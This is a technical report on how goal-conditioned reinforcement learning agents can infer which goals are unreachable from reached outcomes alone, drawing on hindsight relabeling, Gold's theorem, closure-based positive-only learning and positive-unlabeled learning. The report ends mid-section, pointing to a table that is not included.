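# Learning to recognize impossible goals when only achieved outcomes are ever observed

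## Goals, outcomes and what it means for a goal to be unreachable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from their consequences. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal along with its observations of the world, so one trained agent can pursue many goals, such as driving to a certain corner or pushing a box to a certain spot. The goals may come from a user, a planning program that divides a long task into steps, or a random sampler, and any of these may propose a goal the agent can't achieve.

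An agent that trains on its own history has many examples of goals it reached but none labeled "impossible", because nothing that happens to it produces that label. Statisticians have studied closely related problems, in which a learner sees examples of only one class, or examples of one class plus an unlabeled mixture. Their solutions depend on assumptions about how the examples were collected. A goal-reaching agent also has a record of how the world changed after each action, which the standard statistical problem lacks. Knowledge about impossible goals can therefore come from both the observed transitions and assumptions about how goals are sampled and labeled.

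### States, goals and trajectories

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the next state s′ follows with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the state and the goal. One run of a policy from a starting state is an episode, and it produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

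A goal is a condition on the state of the world. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) represents it as a function that equals 1 in states where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot arm must get a puck to stop close to a target on a slippery table, and the target is outside the arm's reach. The goal is still reachable because it concerns only the puck, which the robot can hit so that it slides to the target.

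A condition usually holds in many states. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) therefore treat a goal as a set of states, such as all states in which a cube is in the right place, within some tolerance, whatever the robot's gripper is doing. Such a goal is reachable if at least one state in the set is reachable.

### Hindsight relabeling

Suppose a warehouse robot leaves its dock for shelf B, takes a wrong turn, and ends at shelf A. Andrychowicz and colleagues give a reward of −1 for each step after which the goal does not hold and 0 when it does, so every step of this run earns −1 and the run counts as a failure. Hindsight relabeling trains the agent on the trajectory as if the goal had been a state it reached, here shelf A.

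| Step | Action | State afterwards | Reward if the goal is shelf B | Reward if the goal is shelf A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | corridor | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | forward | junction | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | left | shelf A | −1 | 0 |

The swap is legitimate because the goal influenced only which actions the robot chose, not what those actions did. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the swap with a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The shot gives little information about how to score in this net, but it would have scored in a net further to the right.

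The intermediate stops count too. The robot reached the corridor, the junction and shelf A from the dock, the junction and shelf A from the corridor, and shelf A from the junction. Three steps yield six pairs of a state and a goal reached from it, and T steps through distinct states yield T(T + 1)/2. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by taking the relabeled goal for a step only from that point of the same trajectory or later, so the relabeled examples are successes by construction. Goal sets increase the number further because, as Vélez García and colleagues point out, a state that the agent achieves counts as a success for every goal set that contains it. If D variables describe the state, there are 2^D − 1 ways to choose which of them matter, so with ten variables a single arrival counts as a success for 1,023 goals.

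All of these examples carry the label "reached". The failed run to shelf B also stays in the training data, because Andrychowicz and colleagues always replay the original goal alongside the relabeled ones. Each −1 in that run means only that the goal did not hold after that step on that attempt, so the −1s do not make the run an example of an unreachable goal.

A toy problem in the same paper shows that such a string of −1 rewards does not mean a goal is unreachable. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random target row. Any target is at most n flips away, so every goal is reachable. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion states, and Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that beyond this size a standard algorithm is bound to fail because it will never receive any reward except −1. In their experiment, DQN, a common algorithm that estimates the value of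 actions with a neural network, solved the task for up to 13 bits. With relabeling, it solved the task for up to 50. An agent that fails at 50 bits receives only −1s, just as it would if all its goals were impossible.

The imbalance between the two labels comes more from logic than from any particular algorithm. A goal is reachable if some policy gets there at some time, so one arrival proves it. An unreachable goal is one that no policy will ever reach, and no event in a finite trajectory can establish that.

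### An exact definition

The first hitting time of a goal g, written T(g), is the number of steps until the condition first holds. If it never holds, T(g) is infinite. In a world with chance in it, T(g) is a random quantity whose distribution depends on the starting state s and the policy π. The best chance of ever getting to g from s is then

R(s, g) = max over π of Pr( T(g) < ∞ | start in s, follow π ).

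A goal g is reachable from s if R(s, g) is above zero and unreachable if it is zero. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on expected rewards in Markov decision processes, defines the same quantity as the maximal probability of reaching a set of target states. With a limit of h steps, the condition T(g) < ∞ becomes T(g) ≤ h. *C-Learning* (2020) uses this limited version. It learns to estimate the probability of reaching a goal within h steps after a given action, and the maximum over actions indicates whether the goal is reachable in that time.

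A world with finitely many states can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one state to another whenever some action leads there with probability above zero. The goal is unreachable exactly when no path of arrows leads to it. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses the fact that which states have a maximal probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1 of reaching the goal depends only on which transitions exist, not on how probable they are. In a world with N states, any reachable goal can be reached within N − 1 steps with enough luck, because a shortest path never visits a state twice. Observed transitions are therefore evidence about which goals are reachable, but a transition the agent has never seen may be impossible or merely rare.

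Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) start with a stricter definition in *SUN*, a method for choosing which goals to explore. They call a goal reachable when some policy gets there in bounded expected time. Suppose a ramp delivers the robot to a shelf half the time and otherwise drops it into a pit with no exit. The shelf is reachable in the sense above, since the probability of arrival is one half, but not by the stricter definition, since the runs that never arrive make the expected time infinite. When Yang and colleagues prove that their method rejects unreachable goals, they use the weaker definition, under which a goal is unreachable only if no policy open to the agent can get there. This report uses "reachable" in that weaker sense from here on, because it better fits the word "impossible".

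### Five cases that are easy to confuse

When an agent keeps failing at a goal, at least five different things may be going on.

| Case | What has probability zero | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| No such state | arrival from any state, by any policy, at any time | one box on two shelves at once |
| Closed off from here | arrival from the current state, by any policy, at any time | a room behind a locked door |
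| Too slow | arrival within the limit, by any policy | a shelf 50 steps away, with a limit of 30 |
| Not by this policy | arrival under the policy in use | a shelf on the left, for a robot that always turns right |
| Rare luck | nothing | a room whose latch slips open once in 10,000 pushes |

Only goals with no such state and goals closed off from here are strictly unreachable, and the border between the two is less clear than the table suggests. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives two examples. In the Atari game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a game could start from a wall with a hole in its middle, but no play that begins with a full wall leads to that state. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem with a weak car in a valley, programmers usually describe the state as any position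 between −1.2 and 0.6 combined with any velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, but some of these combinations never occur. For example, the car cannot be moving right at the left edge, because it would have had to gather speed from further left, where there is no track. Whether such a combination counts as "no such state" or as a state closed off depends on whether anyone could place the car in it. The description of the state space does not settle this, and an agent that samples its goals from that description will propose some impossible ones.

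Whether a goal is unreachable depends on where the agent is. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that starts each episode in one of two isolated rooms. Over many episodes it visits tiles in both rooms, so its reached goals include tiles from both, even though every tile in one room is unreachable from the other. Reaching a goal therefore proves only that the goal can be reached from the state the agent started in.

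Shortening the time limit by a single step can make a goal unreachable. In the bit-flipping problem, an episode lasts as many steps as there are bits. A target that differs from the start in every bit takes exactly that many flips, so it is reachable, but it would not be if the episode were one step shorter.

A policy can also fail to reach a state that is reachable. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) explains that if every state offers at least one action that never leads to s at the next step, a policy that always picks such an action will never reach s at that time. This is probably the most common reason for failure early in training, since a new policy is bad at nearly everything, and it is not evidence about whether the goal is possible.

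A reachable goal is hardest to distinguish from an impossible one by observation when success depends on rare luck. If a latch slips open with probability 1 in 10,000 at each push, a robot that pushes it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it open. One may decide that such a goal isn't worth the effort, but it is still reachable.

### Feasible, permanently infeasible, temporarily infeasible

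Work on planning agents offers a coarser division. Many of these agents use a generator, a learned model that proposes future states as targets but sometimes produces states the agent cannot reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) sorts these targets into three categories, given the agent's current state. A feasible target is one that some policy can reach with positive probability, given unlimited time. A permanently infeasible target is not a real state, so no policy can reach it from anywhere. A temporarily infeasible target is a real state that no policy can reach from the current one, though it may be feasible from a different state. Goals that take too long to reach, are beyond the present policy, or are reached only by rare luck all count as feasible in this scheme. The paper also proves that when a target covers several states,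 removing the infeasible ones does not change the probability of reaching it, so the target is infeasible only if all its states are.

In their test world, an ordinary action can make some states unreachable. The agent moves one cell at a time in four directions on a grid, where lava cells end the episode. It has to find a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, and it cannot drop either item. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes this world more fully. It divides the states into four classes by what the agent holds: (0,0) for nothing, (1,0) for the sword only, (0,1) for the shield only and (1,1) for both. The only direct moves between classes are from (0,0) to (1,0) or (0,1), and from either of those to (1,1).

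So an agent that picks up the sword cannot return to a state without it during that episode, even if it walks back to the cell where it started. Among the twelve ordered pairs of different classes, five are open (the four direct moves, and (0,0) to (1,1) in two stages) and seven are closed. The word "temporarily" can mislead here, because an agent that holds the sword cannot reach the goal "standing at the entrance with empty hands" until a new episode puts it in another state.

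Targets that can never be reached in the same world can still look sensible. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a picture of the agent in a cell with lava on all sides. They also mention a more obviously impossible target, a grid with no agent in it.

### A warehouse with a locked door

In the warehouse example, the robot always starts at its dock. It can reach both shelf A, which is nearby, and shelf B, which is far away. The warehouse also has a room behind a locked door. The robot has no key and none of its actions opens the door, so it cannot reach the room from any state it can get into. A proposer with no information about the lock supplies goals in fixed proportions.

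| Proposed goal | Share of proposals | Reachable from the dock? |
|---|---|---|
| Near shelf (A) | 40% | yes |
| Far shelf (B) | 20% | yes |
| Room behind the locked door | 40% | no |

The share of proposed goals that are reachable is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. This share is called the class prior in positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a two-class classifier from examples of one class and an unlabeled sample of both. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses this method to select reachable goals for training. Here the reached goals are the examples of one class, and the proposed goals are the unlabeled sample.

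Real proposers can produce a smaller share of infeasible targets than this one. In the sword-and-shield world, the generator that Zhao and colleagues tested produced about 3% permanently infeasible and 5% temporarily infeasible targets, which puts the class prior near 0.92.

Working out the 0.6 requires the floor plan, which the robot doesn't have. It has only its own trajectories and the stream of proposals, which aren't labeled as reachable or unreachable. Suppose that after 100 proposals it is still a poor navigator and has only ever reached shelf A. Its 20 attempts at shelf B and its 40 attempts at the locked room all failed, and the two sets of attempts look alike if we compare only goals and rewards. Any difference is in the transitions. At the door, the robot pushed and stayed where it was, while on the way to shelf B it may have turned off the corridor before the end.

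### What mistakes cost

If the robot accepts every proposal, 40% of its attempts are futile. The waste can be much worse when an agent seeks out states it has not seen. Fruit and colleagues examine algorithms that explore optimistically, treating any state the agent has never visited as if it held the highest possible reward. If the state is unreachable, the agent never makes the visit that would correct this estimate, so it keeps trying. Its shortfall against the best policy then grows in proportion to time. In the two-room example of Yang and colleagues, an agent that picks the least-visited tile as its goal chooses one in the other room and ends up stuck at the wall. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) notes that even before an agent moves, a planner may waste computation on working out the right action for states that can never be reached from the initial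 one.

Besides wasting effort, an impossible step can make a bad plan look excellent to a planner. If the planner treats the room behind the door as passable, a route across it may look like the shortest way to somewhere else, so the search will prefer it. Zhao and colleagues make this point about LEAP, a planning method that searches for short sequences of subgoals, where a single impossible subgoal can spoil the whole sequence.

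The opposite mistake is to refuse a goal that is possible. A cautious robot could accept only goals it has reached before. After the 100 proposals above, it would accept only shelf A and so refuse a third of the proposals it could in principle fulfil. Fruit and colleagues consider the same kind of caution in exploration, where the agent stays within states it has already visited. It never pursues an unreachable state, but it can get stuck in one part of the world when it could reach better ones, and its losses again grow in proportion to time. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent that wrongly rules out a feasible target may turn to a riskier alternative, possibly an infeasible one.

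A robot that accepts an impossible goal at least produces failed attempts, which may contain some evidence to learn from. If it instead refuses a possible goal, such as going to shelf B, it produces no trajectory toward that goal and is unlikely to discover its mistake unless it reaches the shelf by accident while pursuing another goal.

How cautious the robot should be depends on the stakes and the odds. Let b be the net benefit of reaching a goal and c the loss from a futile attempt, and suppose for simplicity that an attempt at a reachable goal succeeds. If q is the probability that the goal is reachable, an attempt is worthwhile on average when q·b > (1 − q)·c, that is, when q > c/(b + c). For a proposal drawn at random in the warehouse, q is 0.6, so trying is worthwhile if c is less than one and a half times b. Of the proposals that the robot has not yet fulfilled, 20 are for shelf B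 and 40 are for the locked room, so q is one third and trying is worthwhile only if b is more than twice c. The robot could make this calculation itself if it knew the class prior.

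## What reached goals alone can teach

In the hardest version of the problem, the robot has kept no record of the proposals and has only a growing list of goals it has reached from its dock. Let K be the set of all goals reachable from there. The robot has to infer K using only examples that belong to it. Its assumptions are represented by a collection of candidate sets, any of which might be K. In the warehouse, a robot that assumes nothing has eight candidates, one for each way of choosing among shelf A, shelf B and the locked room. Four remain after it reaches shelf A, and two remain after it also reaches shelf B. One contains only the two shelves, and the other also contains the room. Later arrivals can't distinguish between these sets, because the robot only ever reaches shelf A or shelf B, and both sets contain both shelves.

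In any world, the robot's arrival at a goal rules out every candidate that lacks that goal, but no arrival can rule out a candidate that contains every reachable goal plus some impossible ones.

### Gold's theorem

On a common view in linguistics, children face this difficulty because they hear correct sentences but get no information about which strings of words are incorrect. E. Mark Gold formalized the problem in 1967. In his model, a language is a set of sentences, and the learner receives them one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. Every sentence appears at least once. After each one, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that point. A collection of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, for every order of presentation.

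Gold proved that no learner can do this for a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof that also works for a corridor with cells 1, 2, 3 and so on, which may end after any number of cells or go on forever. Suppose a learner could handle all these cases. We show it cell 1 repeatedly until it settles on "one cell", as it must, since the corridor might end there. Then we add cell 2 until it settles on "two cells", and continue in the same way with each new cell. Every cell is eventually shown, so this is a fair presentation of the endless corridor, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and therefore fails. If it instead jumps to "endless" after five cells and stays there, we keep showing the same five cells, and it fails on the corridor that has only five.

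Without the endless corridor, the problem is easily solved by guessing the smallest set that contains every goal reached so far. In the warehouse, this is the cautious policy of accepting only goals already reached, and it gives the right answer once the robot first reaches shelf B. It works because every reachable goal is assumed to turn up eventually, which is not true for a robot that always turns right. Under that assumption, a goal's continued absence is evidence that it is unreachable.

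Johnson mainly aims to correct misreadings of the theorem. Whether a collection is learnable depends on how its sets overlap, not on how complex each set is. If no two candidates share a member, a single example identifies the right one, even among infinitely many. Giving the learner a sensible bias does not make an unlearnable collection learnable, because the theorem covers every rule for turning examples into guesses. One of Johnson's examples of such a bias is a learner that retreats to a smaller language if none of the extra sentences in the larger one has appeared within 1,000 examples. An engineer might well write the same rule for a robot that keeps failing at a goal.

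Johnson also doubts that we can learn much about real children from the theorem. Children only need to learn roughly the right language in normal surroundings, while Gold's learner must learn exactly the right one whatever order the sentences are presented in. The same doubt applies to robots. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a particular robot in an ordinary building may do well with a rule of thumb.

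Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which collections are learnable in Gold's sense. Each candidate needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. For a corridor of n cells, cell n alone is a tell-tale, because any corridor that includes it has at least n cells. The endless corridor has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its cells also lies within some finite corridor.

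### Judging a proposer

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to false statements by language models. K is the set of true statements, and G is the set of statements a model can produce. A detector sees true statements one by one, can check whether any given statement is in G, and must eventually settle on the right answer to whether G lies entirely within K. The proofs don't require the elements to be statements, so K can instead be the set of reachable goals and G the set of goals a proposer can produce. The detector must then determine whether the proposer can produce an impossible goal.

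Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists for a collection exactly when the collection is learnable in Gold's sense. A learner that has settled on K can serve as a detector by checking each member of G against K. Conversely, to learn K from a detector, we run the detector on each candidate in the list as if that candidate were a proposer's output. We eliminate a candidate if the detector reports an impossible goal in it or if it lacks a goal that has been reached. The first remaining candidate is eventually K.

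Negative examples remove the obstacle. If every element eventually appears with a correct label, "in K" or "not in K", the detector only has to look for an element of G labeled "not in K". Karbasi and colleagues show that this works for every countable collection, meaning one whose candidates can be listed one after another. A robot's own trajectories don't provide negative labels, but a designer can provide some by deliberately building impossible tasks.

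Both results assume error-free data and unlimited computation, and neither limits how long the detector may be wrong before it settles. The negative result is therefore the stronger guide to practice, because a detector that fails under these conditions would also fail under harsher ones.

Proposing reachable goals is easier than judging someone else's proposals. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that if K belongs to a countable collection of infinite sets, a learner that sees only members of K can eventually produce new members of K and nothing else. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that for most collections a large class of generators cannot both do this and cover all of K. An agent that sets its own practice goals could therefore learn to avoid impossible ones, though it would never try some possible ones. An agent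 that takes goals from users must also judge the goals it would have left out if it chose its own.

### The closure rule

A robot that cannot name K exactly can still draw some certain conclusions from its arrivals. The closure rule takes all candidates that contain every goal reached so far and accepts a goal only if it belongs to all of them. If S is the set of reached goals and H the collection of candidates, the robot accepts

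clos(S) = the intersection of all h in H with S ⊆ h.

The true set K contains S, so it is one of the sets in the intersection, and the closure cannot include anything outside K. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the closure as the largest set guaranteed to lie inside every surviving candidate. The rule therefore never accepts an unreachable goal, regardless of the policy that produced the arrivals or the order in which they came. A bad navigator gets a closure that is too small, but it still contains only reachable goals. The guarantee fails if K is not among the candidates, or if a faulty sensor reports an arrival that never happened.

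Suppose a lift in a very tall tower starts at the ground and moves a fixed but unknown number of floors at a time. If the robot has stopped at floors 12 and 18, the step must be 1, 2, 3 or 6 floors. With any of these steps, the lift can reach every multiple of 6, so the robot can accept floors 6, 24 and 30 without having visited them. It cannot yet decide about floor 4, which the lift would reach with a step of 2 but not with a step of 6. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly use the same collection, the multiples of each whole number, as an example in which detection is impossible. The collection meets Angluin's condition because the number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, and the greatest common divisor of the floors visited eventually equals the step.

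To be useful, the closure must also grow to cover most of K. Ben-David and colleagues measure this by "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a stricter standard than Gold's. The learner receives independent random draws from the reachable goals, but its errors count over the whole distribution of goals, including impossible ones. For any desired accuracy and confidence, a number of examples fixed in advance must suffice, whatever K and the distribution are. This is possible exactly when the finite intersections of candidates have finite VC dimension, a classical result that they trace to a 1989 thesis by Gereb-Graus. The closure rule is then the learning algorithm.

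The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of goals from which the candidates can pick out every subset. In the tower, they can do this with floors 6, 10 and 15. A step of 2 reaches 6 and 10, a step of 3 reaches 6 and 15, a step of 5 reaches 10 and 15, and a step of 7 reaches none of them. Steps of 1, 6, 10 and 15 give the other four subsets. Products of more primes give larger sets of this kind, so a tower with no top has infinite VC dimension. No fixed number of visits is enough for every step size, even though the robot identifies the step in the limit.

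| What the agent assumes about K | What the closure rule accepts | Does a fixed number of examples suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| A box with sides in known directions | the smallest such box around the reached goals | yes |
| One side of a straight wall at an unknown place and angle | the smallest convex region around the reached goals | no |
| Everything, except perhaps one point | the reached goals only | no |

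### Boxes, walls and holes

For a robot arm whose workspace is a box, the closure of the reached positions is their bounding box, since any box that contains those positions also contains this one. If a gripper on a table has reached the points (1, 2), (4, 1) and (3, 5), the learner can accept as reachable every point with a first coordinate from 1 to 4 and a second from 1 to 5.

In three dimensions, 575 independent examples are enough for 95% confidence that the bounding box misses no more than 5% of the positions the arm tends to reach. The calculation uses six slabs, one just inside each face of the true box, each holding a share ε/6 of those positions. If the sample has a point in every slab, the bounding box misses at most a share ε. The chance that n independent draws all miss a given slab is at most e^(−nε/6), so the chance that they miss at least one of the six is at most 6e^(−nε/6).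 With ε = 0.05, this bound falls below 5% at n = 575. But if there is a pillar in the middle of the workspace, K is not a box, and the rule will accept positions inside the pillar.

A single straight wall is harder to learn than a box, though it seems simpler. Intersections of half-planes form polygons with any number of sides, and these polygons can pick out every subset of points on a circle. The closure is the convex region around the reached goals. If those goals lie on a circle, the closure misses almost every new point on the circle, however many the robot has reached. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) cites half-planes as evidence that almost no interesting collection is learnable from positive examples in the worst case.

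If a workspace may have a hole anywhere, the robot cannot generalize from the points it has reached. Any point it has not reached might be the hole, so some surviving candidate omits that point and the closure rule rejects it. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can also ask whether any particular point is in K and always gets a correct answer. The learner must never accept a point outside K and must cover nearly all of the points it samples. These queries make half-planes learnable, but they do not make "everything, except perhaps one point" learnable when there are infinitely many points. That class has a VC dimension of only 1, because no candidate omits two points at once, so it would be easy to learn from examples with both labels. The harm from overlooking a single missing point depends on how often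 someone asks for it, and in the warehouse 40% of proposals are for the same locked room.

### The 15-puzzle

In the 15-puzzle, impossible goals look just like possible ones. Fifteen numbered tiles and a blank fill a four-by-four frame, and a move slides a neighboring tile into the blank. Conrad, in *The 15-Puzzle (and Rubik’s Cube)*, recounts that Sam Loyd offered $1,000 in the 1890s to anyone who could swap tiles 14 and 15 and leave everything else in place. This is impossible. Each slide swaps the blank with a tile, and the blank must return to its original corner, so it moves up as often as down and left as often as right. The number of slides is therefore even, and an even number of swaps can never have the same result as a single swap. With the blank in its corner, the tiles have 15! = 1,307,674,368,000 arrangements, and Conrad proves that exactly half of them, 653,837,184,000, are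 reachable from the solved board.

A generic classifier judges an arrangement by its similarity to others, which gives it little useful information here. All 105 arrangements that differ from a reachable one by a single swap of two tiles are unreachable. Knowing where even 13 of the tiles are doesn't help either, because the other two can go in either order, and exactly one of those orders is reachable.

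Now suppose the learner assumes that the reachable arrangements form a group. We can think of each arrangement as a rearrangement of the solved board. In a group, carrying out two reachable rearrangements in turn gives a reachable one, and so does undoing one. This is true of the puzzle because every slide is reversible and the numbers on the tiles do not affect how they slide. The blank has to be in the same place in every arrangement, since otherwise one sequence of slides might not leave the blank where the next sequence needs it to start.

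The closure is then the smallest group that contains the reached arrangements, which is everything the learner can obtain by combining them. For example, four slides move tile 11 to tile 12's place, tile 12 to tile 15's place, and tile 15 to tile 11's place. From this single arrival the learner can accept three arrangements: the solved board, the one it reached, and the result of repeating that rotation. Conrad shows that 13 such rotations, each involving tiles 11 and 12 and one other, generate all 654 billion reachable arrangements. Two arrivals are enough if one rotates tiles 1, 2 and 3 and the other moves all fifteen tiles one place along in a cycle. Shifting the tiles, rotating three and shifting back rotates any three consecutive tiles, and these rotations generate the rest.

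The learner makes quick progress even when the sequence of arrivals is unhelpful. Each time it reaches an arrangement outside its closure, the closure at least doubles, because the size of a group is a multiple of the size of any group inside it. The closure starts with one arrangement, and 40 doublings would make it larger than the number of reachable arrangements, so at most 39 arrivals can fall outside it before it is complete.

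At that point two candidates remain, the reachable half and the set of all arrangements, and every future arrival will fit both. The learner correctly declines to swap tiles 14 and 15, but its arrivals do not prove that the swap is impossible. Both that proof and the reason for assuming a group depend on the transitions, meaning how the blank moves. Also, if the learner confused two tiles when recording even one reached arrangement, its complete closure would grow from the reachable half to all 1.3 trillion arrangements.

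### When the guess must be one of the candidates

The closure is not always one of the candidates. Suppose a robot knows that its key opens only room 1, only room 2, or rooms 1 and 2 plus exactly one unknown room numbered 3 or higher. After the robot has entered rooms 1 and 2, the closure rule accepts only those two, though the robot knows that a third room is open. This doesn't matter for a robot that only screens proposals, but a planner may need a complete map that could be true.

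Theorists call a learner "proper" if it always names a candidate. Natarajan showed in 1987 that if a proper learner must never accept an impossible goal, the collection must be closed under intersection, meaning the overlap of any two candidates is also a candidate. He conjectured that this condition is necessary even if the learner may make some false acceptances. Ben-David and colleagues refute this with the collection in the example. If their learner has seen rooms 1 and 2 often enough and no others, it names those two plus a third room chosen at random from N possibilities. Any particular closed room has at most a 1 in N chance of being accepted, so false acceptances are rare on average however the proposals are distributed.

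They then prove that a collection is properly learnable exactly when it has finite VC dimension and allows a general form of this spreading. For any small share η, there must be a list of surviving candidates, with length depending only on η, in which each goal outside the closure appears in at most a share η of the sets. The workspace with a possible hole fails this test because a list of 20 candidates omits at most 20 points, and every other unreached point belongs to all 20 sets.

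### What a reference sample changes

The impossibility results for PAC learning allow any distribution of goals, including one that puts much of its weight on a hole the learner has no way to find. Lee and colleagues limit this freedom. They give the learner, besides its reached goals, unlabeled goals from a reference distribution D. Errors count under another distribution D*, which D must cover in the sense that for every set of goals S,

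D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q),

with known constants σ between 0 and 1 and q at least 1. The reference sample can therefore be quite poor. If half of it comes from D* and the other half is junk, the condition holds with σ = ½ and q = 1. But it must not leave out any kind of goal that people actually ask for.

Under this condition, every collection with finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including the half-planes and the workspace with one possible hole. With q = 1, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the VC dimension and with the inverse square of the permitted error. A candidate that fits the reached goals may still be far too large, so the learner uses the reference sample to estimate how much each candidate would accept beyond those goals.

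In the warehouse, the proposed goals can serve as the reference sample. The locked room is often proposed but never reached. If the reached goals are a fair random draw from the reachable proposals, this is strong evidence that the room is unreachable. That condition does not hold for the robot that has reached only shelf A, where the same reasoning would also rule out shelf B.

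## Positive-unlabeled learning: adding proposed goals without labels

If the robot records the goals it proposes as well as those it reaches, it has the data that positive-unlabeled (PU) learning requires. The reached goals are the positives, and the proposals are the unlabeled sample. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give medical records as an example. A patient's record lists the diseases that doctors have found, but the patient may also have a disease that nobody looked for. Likewise, a proposed goal that the robot has not reached may still be possible.

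Let P be the distribution of the reachable goals among the proposals, N the distribution of the unreachable ones, and F the distribution of all proposals together. If π is the class prior, then

F = πP + (1 − π)N.

In the warehouse π is 0.6, and the distributions are as follows.

| Goal | P (reachable) | N (unreachable) | F (all proposals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near shelf (A) | 2/3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Far shelf (B) | 1/3 | 0 | 0.2 |
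| Room behind the locked door | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the robot now navigates well enough that its reached goals follow P, so two thirds of them are shelf A and one third are shelf B. The robot can estimate P from its reached goals and F from the proposals, but it does not observe N or π.

### One sample or two

PU data can arise in two ways. In the single-sample setting, someone draws one set of examples and labels some of the positives in it. In the two-sample setting, the positives come from one source and the unlabeled examples from an independent one.

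An agent's log can fit either the single-sample or the two-sample setting. If each entry records a proposed goal and whether the robot reached it, the log is a single sample. Hindsight relabeling adds goals that the robot reached instead of the proposed ones. These form a second sample, so the two-sample setting fits better, provided the relabeled goals resemble the reachable proposals. A designer should therefore leave out stops such as the corridor, which nobody proposes.

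Elkan and Noto (2008) point out in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that a single sample is more informative than two, because the share of labeled examples is evidence about π. If the robot reached 30 of its 100 proposals, π is probably at least about 0.3. With two samples, the ratio of their sizes depends only on how much of each the designer collected.

Confusing the two settings leads to errors. Suppose the robot reaches half of its reachable proposals, 20 for shelf A and 10 for shelf B, and the designer treats the remaining 70 as the unlabeled sample. Only 30 of those 70 are reachable, so the class prior drops from 0.6 to 0.43. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If the robot reaches a share c of the reachable proposals, the prior among the rest is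 (1 − c)π/(1 − cπ). Putting the reached proposals back into the unlabeled sample, as the paper proposes, restores the original mixture.

### Ranking goals without the class prior

The simplest approach is to train an ordinary classifier to tell reached goals from all other proposals, as if the others were impossible. Its scores are too low, because many of the supposed negatives are reachable. Elkan and Noto show that the classifier still ranks goals correctly under an assumption they call "selected completely at random" (SCAR). Here, SCAR means that every reachable proposal has the same probability c of appearing among the reached ones. Bekker and Davis call this probability the propensity when it may vary between examples. SCAR is a strong assumption for a robot, because near goals are usually easier to reach than far ones.

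The proof takes one line. An impossible goal never appears among the reached ones, so

Pr(reached | g) = Pr(reachable | g) · Pr(reached | reachable, g) = c · Pr(reachable | g).

The score is thus the probability we want multiplied by a positive constant c, so the order of the goals stays the same. If the robot reaches half of its reachable proposals, c is 0.5, and the score is 0.5 for both shelves and 0 for the locked room. Dividing by c gives 1 for the shelves and 0 for the locked room.

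The constant c does matter when the robot has to decide which goals to accept, because no score can exceed c. If the robot reaches only a fifth of its reachable proposals, every score is at most 0.2, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 would reject every goal. The right cut-off is 0.5c, which is 0.1 in this example.

Elkan and Noto also use the scores to reweight the data. Suppose staff leave a storeroom open half the time and the robot receives 100 proposals to go there without being told whether it is open. Fifty are reachable and the robot reaches 25 of them, so 25 of the remaining 75 are also reachable. Each of those 75 should count as one third of a positive example and two thirds of a negative one. In general the positive share is

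w = ((1 − c)/c) · (score/(1 − score)),

which gives one third for c = 0.5 and a score of 0.25. A second classifier, trained on the weighted examples, then estimates reachability directly.

They applied their methods to a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes, aiming to find proteins missing from it. Nobody had a list of proteins that did not belong. They trained on 2,453 database records and 4,906 unlabeled records, and manual inspection showed that 348 of the unlabeled records were positives. Both of their methods did better than the best earlier one.

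The ranking argument also applies to two samples. If the robot trains on equal numbers of reached and proposed goals, the ideal score for a goal is P/(P + F). Shelf A scores (2/3)/(2/3 + 0.4) = 0.625, and shelf B scores (1/3)/(1/3 + 0.2) = 0.625. The scores are equal because the robot reaches shelf A twice as often as shelf B and people also propose it twice as often. The locked room scores 0.

To turn a score into a probability, the robot needs π, because

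Pr(reachable | g) = π · P/F.

P/F is 5/3 for both shelves. Suppose the robot accepts a goal if it is more likely to be reachable than not. The table shows how its decision depends on the value of π it assumes.

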